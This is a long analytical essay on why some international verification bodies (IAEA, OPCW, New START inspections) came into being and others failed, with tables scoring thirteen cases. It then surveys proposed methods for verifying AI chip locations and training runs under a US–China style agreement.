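*Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* (The Strategist, 2023), by a former disarmament adviser to New Zealand, blames the list of 44 states that must all ratify the test-ban treaty. By this account, India had promised not to block the treaty, though it would not join, and changed its mind only when the negotiators made its ratification compulsory. India proposed instead that any 65 ratifications should suffice, as in the chemical weapons treaty. The test-ban treaty passed that number more than twenty years ago. On this view, the rule created some of the opposition that then defeated the treaty.

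UNIDIR's history supports part of this. Both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 partial test ban took effect without every important state, and more joined later. France and China, for example, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect. UNIDIR also cites a former American official who remembered a memo from Moscow proposing that the five nuclear powers conclude the comprehensive test ban among themselves. If he remembered correctly, Russia's insistence on including India, Israel and Pakistan was a bargaining position.

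One argument against blaming the rule is that most nuclear-armed states would be outside the test ban even without it. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only Britain and France are currently parties. If ratification by any 65 states had been enough to bring the treaty into force, inspectors would have been at work for two decades, but they would have had no right to enter the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and would have lost access to Russia in 2023. They could not have investigated the American charge that China tested a weapon in 2020.

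The rule also did not create India's interest in testing. UNIDIR cites later reports that Prime Minister Vajpayee authorised nuclear tests on 16 May 1996, twelve days before Ramaker's draft appeared. His government fell before it could carry them out, and India tested two years later, after he had returned to office. The American senators who worried about verification would have worried about it under any entry-into-force rule.

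The ratification count may also exaggerate how much support a working treaty would have, because states risk little by ratifying while inspectors cannot visit. The Strategist article itself warns that if negotiators reopened the treaty to lower the threshold, many of its parties might not sign again.

A consensus rule does harm of its own by letting disputes about one subject stop work on another, so a government can block a treaty to which it has no strong objection. China and Russia, for example, held up the fissile material talks over weapons in space. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes a similar problem at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences, where demands that members take sides on the wars in Iran or Ukraine make deadlock almost certain.

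### Landmines as a test

Negotiating without the objectors should achieve little if a blocking rule only reveals opposition that would defeat the agreement anyway. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines tried this approach. Talks under an older weapons convention, which worked by consensus, had produced tighter restrictions but no ban by May 1996. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

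Governments settled the text of the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let two-thirds of the participants adopt it. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 governments signed. The treaty required ratification by any 40 states and took effect in March 1999. Its members have since destroyed tens of millions of stored mines.

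This is good evidence that a consensus rule can prevent a useful treaty. It is weaker evidence about verification, because the landmine ban has no inspection body. Members report on themselves each year, and campaigners publish their own checks. A majority of members can send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, but in the treaty's first 25 years they never did.

The treaty also does not include the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan. A country with mines in its fields benefits from clearing them whatever those governments do. A non-member's behavior matters more to the states on its border, and in the winter of 2025–26 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

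Supporters of nuclear disarmament used the same method for the TPNW, a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, which the General Assembly's members negotiated in 2017. It took effect in 2021 after 50 ratifications, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) finds that from about three and a half years after the treaty opened for signature, countries joined it more slowly than they had joined earlier treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The treaty created no inspectorate either, and leaves members to choose an authority later if a nuclear-armed state wants to disarm under it.

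Governments could negotiate a fissile material treaty in this way now. But India would be unlikely to stop production while Pakistan continued, and China has not promised to stop. Inspectors might work mainly in countries that do not make fissile material for weapons, including those that stopped in the 1990s. The treaty could still be worthwhile because it would test the methods and confirm that old plants stay closed, but it would not slow the countries that are expanding their arsenals.

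## Verification bodies that were built

Some verification bodies were established despite many of the obstacles that defeated other proposals, so they can be compared with the failures. The IAEA inspects nuclear technology, which has civilian uses, and the OPCW inspects private companies that have trade secrets. The governments that created these two bodies also distrusted each other.

### A smaller agency after the Baruch Plan

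In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN General Assembly. Under the Baruch Plan an authority would have owned every dangerous plant, but Eisenhower's agency would have worked more like a bank. The nuclear powers would pay in uranium and plutonium, and the agency would supply it to other countries for peaceful use. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, explains that such deposits were also meant to shrink the stockpiles and so lead slowly to disarmament. (Fischer helped negotiate the agency's Statute and then worked there for more than twenty years, so he is well informed but not detached.)

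The United States began drafting the IAEA Statute with seven friendly countries. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955 and pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235. A group of twelve countries wrote most of the final text in eight weeks in early 1956, and 81 governments adopted it that October. In *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Goldschmidt (1977) calls this a major step towards worldwide control of nuclear energy, ten years after the first attempts.

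The Statute dropped most of what had divided the two sides in 1946. Governments would keep their own plants. The agency would inspect only material and equipment it had helped to supply, or that governments asked it to inspect, so a country could build a bomb from its own uranium without breaking the rules. No country had to destroy a bomb or hand over a mine, which removed the dispute about who should go first. If the agency's Board found a violation, it would report to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Soviet Union, which had a veto in the Council, had proposed the clause on reporting there. Fischer notes that Baruch had wanted to avoid this arrangement.

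American officials had serious doubts about whether inspection would work. Some estimates of how many inspectors a single plant would need were extremely high. Officials also saw that spreading nuclear technology would make weapons easier to build. John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the United States should abandon the policy, and decided that it should not, because less careful suppliers would take over the market.

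Countries that accepted inspection would receive nuclear material, equipment and training. But according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*, developing countries feared that the agency's inspections and accounting rules, called safeguards, would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". India tried to weaken the safeguards, with some Soviet support.

India also solved the problem of who would sit on the Board, which would approve safeguards agreements, appoint inspectors and judge violations. Its formula gave lasting seats to the five countries most advanced in nuclear technology and to the leading country in each region without one of those five. Nine of the twelve drafting countries could expect such a seat. No Board member has a veto, since a majority decides most questions. The Statute took effect in July 1957 after 18 ratifications, which had to include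 at least three of the five leading nuclear countries.

For several years the new agency "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", Fischer recalled in a later article. Nuclear material was plentiful, and many members of the US Congress preferred to supply it directly to countries they trusted. The agency first applied safeguards in 1959, to a Japanese research reactor, and carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small reactor in Norway, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

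### From declared material to hidden plants

The agency's powers grew when governments became worried. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and inspecting individual reactors was clearly not going to stop others. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they received promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and of disarmament negotiations by the nuclear powers. The five recognised nuclear powers, which had the most military secrets, gave up very little secrecy because they did not have to accept inspections, although they later volunteered some civilian sites.

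Under this system, a state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure samples, check the records, and use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved material between visits. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a country needs for one bomb, which the agency sets at 25 kilograms for weapons-grade uranium. The method works well for declared material but reveals little about a plant the state has not declared.

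Iraq exploited this gap. It accepted regular inspections of its declared material while running a secret weapons programme, partly at the same research centre. Inspectors discovered the programme only after the 1991 war. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, experts have since concluded that Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test.

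Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed that the agency had a right and a duty to look for undeclared material. The agency soon used this authority in North Korea, where samples suggested that the government had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites, and North Korea refused.

In May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. Under the protocol, the state also reports on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its factories for items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can visit other places to settle a question. They can wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles of uranium can show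 how far a plant has enriched it. The state can limit what inspectors see in order to protect unrelated secrets, an arrangement called managed access. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

Fischer finds that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the International Atomic Energy Agency at a distance when things went well and gave it more to do after violations or accidents. A body that starts with weak powers can therefore gain stronger ones, but perhaps only after it has missed something serious.

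### What the chemical companies agreed to

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, placed thousands of private plants under international inspection. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade group, had worked with the negotiators through much of the 1980s. Iraq had used Western ingredients to make poison gas, and companies that made no weapons did not want the public to associate them with chemical warfare. They also expected a treaty sooner or later and preferred to help write it. In 1989, industry representatives at a conference in Canberra publicly supported a ban. Companies advised on what a plant could reasonably declare and how inspectors should protect confidential information.

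The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents. A member may have only one small general-purpose facility for making Schedule 1 chemicals, and inspectors visit it twice a year on average, according to the American Chemical Society. Plants that make common industrial chemicals receive far fewer visits, so a company making ordinary products faces a much lighter burden than it would if every plant had to meet the same standard.

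Companies had a financial reason to want their governments to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that members may trade Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only with each other. In 1997 the American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. The drug companies that opposed routine visits under the biological weapons protocol faced no comparable loss.

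From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants, and Britain also practised at secret military sites. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the British official John Walker lists what his government learned from its trials. Inspectors could be given some access to any building, however sensitive, if the staff prepared it carefully. Hosts who were too helpful made inspectors suspicious. Hosts could often use existing paperwork, such as safety records, to answer a question without exposing anything secret.

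The convention's rules for managed access are based on this experience. A host may cover equipment, put away papers and switch off computers. It can let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing all of them, and limit chemical analysis to substances relevant to the convention. If it keeps inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. The United States had proposed much freer inspections in 1984, but once the Soviet Union accepted the idea, the United States began to want limits, much as it had in the INF talks.

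### The inspection that no state requests

Routine visits cover declared plants, but any member can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within twelve hours. The biological weapons protocol would instead have required a majority to vote for an inspection, which would have made it much easier for an accused state with many allies to avoid one.

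No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither asked for an inspection. Among the reasons, Tucker mentions political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return. Trial inspections had used teams of only about ten people, too few for a large factory or base, so nobody knew how well a real inspection would work.

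A government that requests an inspection also risks making the accused look innocent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government is 80 per cent sure a site is making weapons, and that inspectors find proof at 40 per cent of guilty sites. There is then a 68 per cent chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.4) that the inspectors find nothing. If so, the accused would claim that the inspection had proved its innocence, although the government would still have good reason to think it guilty.

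Alliances make states even less likely to request a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that formal challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the violator. Syria, which Russia protected, is the obvious example. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites after a chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre, in 2017 and reported no sign of banned work. But Syria could have obstructed a challenge inspection too.

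In practice, members have used milder options instead of the challenge inspection. The OPCW has sent fact-finding missions to Syria with the government's consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can also ask for clarification and, if its concern remains after 60 days, request a special session of all members. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that some states had sought clarification about Sudan, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The *Washington Post* had reported that the Sudanese authorities kept a secret stock of chlorine weapons. Sudan will lose its seat on the Executive Council, which is examining the allegations, when new members take over in May 2027 (allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) describes the vote).

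### Violations that inspectors missed or could not stop

Iran shows both kinds of limit. An exile group, not the IAEA, exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed violations, and the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how this pressure led to the 2015 agreement, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. Iran was complying when the United States withdrew in 2018, and reduced its compliance as American sanctions returned. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency within weeks. North Korea had already gone further, leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

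Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept some weapons and went on using them. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, notes that Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. He adds that in 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW had not officially investigated.

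Progress in Syria resumed only after its government fell in December 2024. The new government cooperated, and the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, as Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports.

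A large contributor can weaken a verification body by withholding money, without leaving it or voting against anything. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause the destruction of chemical weapons in Syria. A month earlier, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) had reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

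New START, which took effect in 2011, shows how quickly inspections between two countries can stop. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections paused during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. Russia, which had tolerated inspections for a decade, formally halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. President Putin cited Western support for Ukraine, including alleged help with drone attacks on Russian bomber bases. Both governments said they would respect the limits, but neither could use the treaty's inspections to confirm that the other did. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

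New START had no verification body that could have kept working during the quarrel. The two governments sent their own inspectors and met in a commission that decided by consensus. This is normal for bilateral treaties. In a dataset of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time.

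### Inspection, enforcement and a study of 53 treaties

In Iran, North Korea and Syria, inspectors found violations that governments then failed to stop. A large statistical study, published in 2022 by Poirier, Hoffman and their colleagues, seems at first to support the broader conclusion that oversight achieves little without enforcement. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the study. Poirier told the magazine Nautilus that the team had searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail for their results to be combined, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

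Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties in the other fields had no measurable effect overall. Treaties in those other fields did better when they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion, but mechanisms for oversight, complaints and transparency made no measurable difference.

Although inspection is a form of oversight, the study provides very little evidence about verification bodies. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that 28 of the 53 treaties dealt with human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and none of the 28 had an enforcement mechanism. Two of the five environmental treaties did, so the finding about enforcement outside trade is based on only those two. The study also left out agreements between only two countries, such as the INF Treaty and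 New START.

Another weakness of the result on oversight is that governments usually demand inspectors where they expect cheating. Suppose that, without inspectors, 40 per cent of states would break a weapons treaty and 10 per cent would break an easier treaty. If only the weapons treaty has inspectors, and they cut cheating on it to 10 per cent, a simple comparison of the two treaties would show no benefit from inspection.

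Statistics can't easily fix this for arms control. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that an ideal test would compare our world with another version of it. So few countries have sought nuclear weapons that reclassifying a few events can change the result.

### Six conditions in thirteen cases

Comparing individual cases has the same small-sample problem, but it can include bodies that never opened. The table below covers the main proposals for international or foreign inspectors or, for cyberattacks, investigators. It leaves out agreements that provided for neither, such as the naval treaties of the 1920s and the partial test ban of 1963.

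The six conditions are:

- **Gain:** the necessary states all expected to benefit from restraint.
- **Detection:** available methods could reveal important violations.
- **Exposure:** the states could tolerate what inspectors would learn.
- **Order:** they accepted the sequence of steps and the penalties.
- **Standard:** they agreed on how much undetected cheating to risk.
- **Rule:** one objector could not stop the body from opening.

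Each score applies to the time when governments were deciding, so New START's scores are for 2010 and not for 2022.

| Case | Gain | Detection | Exposure | Order | Standard | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never opened or took effect** | | | | | | |
| Disarmament conference, 1932–34 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Complete test ban talks, 1958–63 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
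| START II, 1993 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Biological weapons protocol, 1995–2001 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Fissile material treaty, 1995– | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996– | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Cyber attribution body, 2014– | Partly | No | No | Not discussed | Not discussed | No |
| **Opened or took effect** | | | | | | |
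| IAEA, 1957 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| INF inspections, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN commissions for Iraq, 1991 | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| OPCW, 1997 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| New START inspections, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

START II never took effect because Russia made its ratification conditional on the United States keeping the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States withdrew from that treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day.

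Gain, exposure and order best separate the cases that opened from those that didn't. Four of the five that opened have a clear yes on all three. Of the eight others, one has a clear yes on gain, one on order and two on exposure, but none has all three. The test ban talks came closest, which fits how they ended, in a dispute over a few inspections a year.

The ability to detect violations hardly distinguishes the bodies that opened from those that did not. Detection was clearly possible in two of the five cases that opened and three of the eight that did not. Governments created the IAEA while their own experts doubted that safeguards would work, and they still haven't brought the 1996 test ban into force, although its sensors work well. Better instruments may be necessary for some agreements, but they did not decide the outcome in most of these cases.

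Agreement on how much inspection is enough matters less than the test ban talks suggest. The IAEA and the OPCW both opened while governments still disagreed on this. The IAEA's founders left much of the question to its Board, which could tighten the rules later, whereas the test ban negotiators tried to settle the number of inspections in advance.

The effect of the decision rule is harder to judge. A single objector could stop any of the eight cases that failed, but the same was true of the INF Treaty and New START, which needed only two governments to agree. The OPCW is a mixed case because its treaty needed consensus during negotiation but not to enter into force. Negotiators finished the treaty in 1992 in the same Geneva conference that has since failed, under the same consensus rule, to negotiate on fissile material. Any 65 ratifications were then enough to bring it into force. A blocking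 rule does the most damage when many states can use it and at least one wants to.

The Iraq commissions did not clearly meet any of the six conditions, but they opened anyway because the Security Council imposed them on a country that had just lost a war. None of the conditions is therefore strictly necessary. Gain, exposure and order look necessary only for bodies that states join by choice, and the table includes just four of those.

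Much of this depends on judgement. Random assignment of the thirteen outcomes would produce a split on gain at least as favourable to the cases that opened about 3 per cent of the time. But the IAEA's score could reasonably be "partly", since its founding members gained access to technology and gave up almost nothing. That one change raises the figure to about 12 per cent. The cases are also not independent, because the United States took part in nearly all of them and diplomats copied ideas from one treaty to the next.

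Hindsight makes the gain scores the most doubtful, because the best evidence that governments expected to benefit from an agreement is often that they signed it. The exposure scores are more reliable because officials' own papers from the time of the talks record their fears.

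## What could be verified about AI chips and training runs

Of the six conditions, detection and exposure depend most on the technology. For artificial intelligence, detection depends on what inspectors could learn from developers' chips, and exposure depends on what else they would find out in the process.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, computers process huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust these numbers until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Both take so much calculation that developers use specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, and connect thousands of them into a cluster inside a data centre. They measure the amount of calculation, called compute, in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A compute threshold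 is a number of operations above which a training run would have to be declared or would be prohibited. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Most verification proposals concentrate on chips because data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are as easy to copy as a cyber weapon. Advanced chips are also hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, three firms make the high-speed memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips.

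A verification body could try to establish where the chips are, whether anyone has used them for a large training run, and whether a developer tested a model as it claims. MIRI, a research institute that expects powerful AI to kill everyone if companies build it under current conditions, treats these as separate problems in its *Summary*. Work on them is at very different stages.

### Where the chips are

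The body could keep a registry of new chips. Each chip would get an identity number at the factory, and the body would track the chip through testing and packaging to a known data centre. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 methods from ready to speculative and judged that a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

A trusted server can also help confirm a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for under $1 million over several years. But MIRI warns that current chips are not secure enough to stop a well-resourced attacker from faking the replies.

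A registry started now would miss the chips that companies already own. States would have to declare those, and the body would need some way to find any they left out. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Smaller known companies own some of the rest, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres covered sites with 15 per cent of the chips.

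Satellites can find the biggest clusters without the host's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. The table gives chip counts in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

| Chips | Power | What an observer sees from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
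| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit of about 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But they could not rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

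Inspectors could visit every large data centre in the world, since a 2023 estimate put the number above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325. The same estimate gave 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is too many for any inspectorate of the usual size to visit regularly.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. A shared database of news, company announcements and shipping records did best, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Hardware inventories for each data centre did badly, because they need a central body with the power to demand them. Nuclear safeguards start from inventories, so the IAEA's most basic method could not be used for AI until such a body existed.

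### What the chips have been doing

Most chips that run a model can also train one, so finding a cluster does not show what it is for. Inspectors can count the chips and see how they are connected, and may be able to confirm that a site could not support a large training run. If the site could support one, they need evidence of what the chips were used for.

Training leaves traces outside the chip because it draws a lot of power for long periods and moves large amounts of data between chips. According to Ansari, software that looks for such patterns has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but only where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise their work. False alarms would also be a problem, as they were for biological inspections.

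A more reliable method is to have the operator declare its work and then check a sample. This would take several steps.

1. The operator keeps a log of every job, including the code and data.
2. Devices on the cables between the data centre and the outside world compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data is. The verifier receives the hashes immediately.
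3. Later, the verifier picks some records at random, and the operator sends the original data to a secure facility. If the hashes match, the operator has not changed anything since.
4. The facility runs the declared jobs again and compares the results with the record.
5. The verifier learns whether they agree, and nothing else.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device for the second step. Two rival governments would be unlikely to trust the same chip, so the design does not require them to. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives the operator an exact copy of the signal that goes to the verifier, so the operator can check that only hashes leave the building. The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out unnoticed, though it would not stop the training run itself.

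The sampling works well because each check takes little effort, so a verifier can make many. If an operator has falsified a share p of its records, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With one record in 1,000 falsified, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding one, however many records there are. The test ban negotiators argued over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven, but an automated system could make thousands. If only one record in 10,000 is false, however, the chance with 3,200 checks falls to 27 per cent, and the verifier would need 32,000 checks to raise it to 96 per cent.

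The design has limitations. The devices monitor only the data that passes through their own cables, so somebody has to watch the building for other connections. Repeating a job does not always give exactly the same output, and an operator could hide information in the differences. The operator must also store all the data for as long as the verifier might ask for it. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they had not built one when they published.

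*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that the two governments each supply computers they trust, run each repeat job on both sets and compare the answers.

With attestation, the chip itself would do some of this work instead of outside devices. It uses a secret key built in by the manufacturer to sign a record of the software it ran. The H100 can already do this on a small scale. But in April 2026 Ansari wrote that Nvidia's system did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, and the largest training runs use thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into a similar protected area in Intel's processors. Since no chip can be completely tamper-proof, Ansari suggests aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do.

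This table gives Ansari's ratings, except for the network devices, which come from Cankaya and colleagues.

| Method | What it could show | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has and of what kind | Ready |
| Power monitoring | That a large cluster is running | Ready for rough detection; picking out AI work needs engineering |
| Chip registry | Who received each new chip | Needs engineering |
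| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering; resistance to serious tampering needs research |
| Recognising training from its traces | Whether a job looks like training | Ready if operators cooperate |
| Network devices | A fixed record of what entered and left | Designed |
| Proof that a training run went as declared | Which steps and data produced a model | Needs research |
| Attestation across a whole cluster | What software the chips ran | Needs research |
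| Counters inside chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research |

Counters inside chips would be the most direct way to check compute use against a threshold. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips.

### Whether a developer tested the model it released

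Governments might also want proof that a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A verification body would first have to confirm that the released model is the one that was tested, which is fairly easy in principle because a hash of the model's weights would reveal a swap. The developer does not want outsiders to copy the model, and the testers do not want the developer to see the questions in advance. Both could send their material to a protected computer that runs the test and releases only the score.

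A verification body could confirm that a developer had run an agreed test correctly without knowing whether the test would reveal dangerous abilities. MIRI notes that AI abilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

For now, outside checks depend on developers' consent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced in September 2026 that the company planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A company can withdraw such access, but a treaty could make it compulsory.

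### Visible buildings with mixed contents

Vaynman and Volpe's two properties place a large data centre among the easier cases to verify, because it is easy to recognise, much like a missile silo. The work inside it falls in their "dead zone", where states need close inspection but cannot tolerate it. A forbidden training run looks very similar to a permitted one, and the same cluster may be used for research, commercial services, intelligence analysis and military programs.

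Governments could separate military AI work from the rest, as the superpowers separated missiles from space rockets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, advises them not to put AI data centres next to advanced military equipment. But separate buildings would help less if an army rents its computing from the companies that serve everyone else. If a treaty exempted military clusters, the ones a rival fears most would go unchecked.

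Better monitoring tools do not necessarily solve this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) argues that a new tool's effect depends on how much it can see without the other state's consent, how well states can control and demonstrate what it collects, and whether it helps them hide things. Small satellites make agreements more likely because they watch from outside, so relying on them for a treaty exposes nothing extra. A human inspector is harder to control than a fixed camera because the host can decide where inspectors go and take away their notes, but cannot control where they look or know what they remember.

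Vaynman expected that using AI to analyse monitoring data would make agreements less likely. States keep such software secret, and nobody can be sure what it might extract from the data, so the inspected state cannot tell how much it has revealed.

### Daley's loop

Daley developed this concern in August 2026 by imagining an agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run on covered chips that exceeded a certain number of operations, and would ban undeclared runs of that size. Neither would have to stop developing AI. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing, which Daley assumes both would want.

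National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and other operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run by both governments would compare selected records with lists of chips, and could request managed access if it found a discrepancy. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley stresses speed, because it would be too late for a warning if the secretariat discovered a forbidden run after the developer had copied the finished model.

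Daley's main claim is that the familiar problems of verification make each other worse. The inspected state fears that its records will reveal more than whether it is complying, so it provides less information. The other government then becomes less certain that the inspected state is complying. Officials and legislators whose approval the agreement needs use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the inspected state's fear.

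AI can speed up the work of inferring sensitive information from inspection records. A series of harmless-looking totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The inspected state must also worry about what better software will find in the same records years later. Better analysis by the monitor might therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

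The loop is plausible, but not all the older cases follow it. Better seismometers in the test ban talks and the X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory reduced the need for intrusion because they measured little besides compliance. A computing cluster's records reveal much more, so Daley's warning applies to AI only to the extent that no one can limit those records to what is needed to check compliance.

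Daley calls the missing property filterability. Monitors must be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else they might learn, and the inspected state must be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore other secrets isn't enough. Daley wants researchers to measure how much a system leaks when monitors question it repeatedly and combine the answers with other data. Recent work has reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it an open question whether any system could limit leaks across a whole agreement with a hostile state.

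Filtering also has a limit that better engineering cannot remove. Under Daley's agreement, a laboratory would have to announce a large training run before starting it, and the date of that run is a valuable secret. As Vaynman points out, nothing can reduce the trade-off when the same information both proves compliance and creates the danger. A filter can protect the model's design, but a government that joins has to accept that rivals will know when its laboratories start large training runs.

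### The case for filtering in hardware

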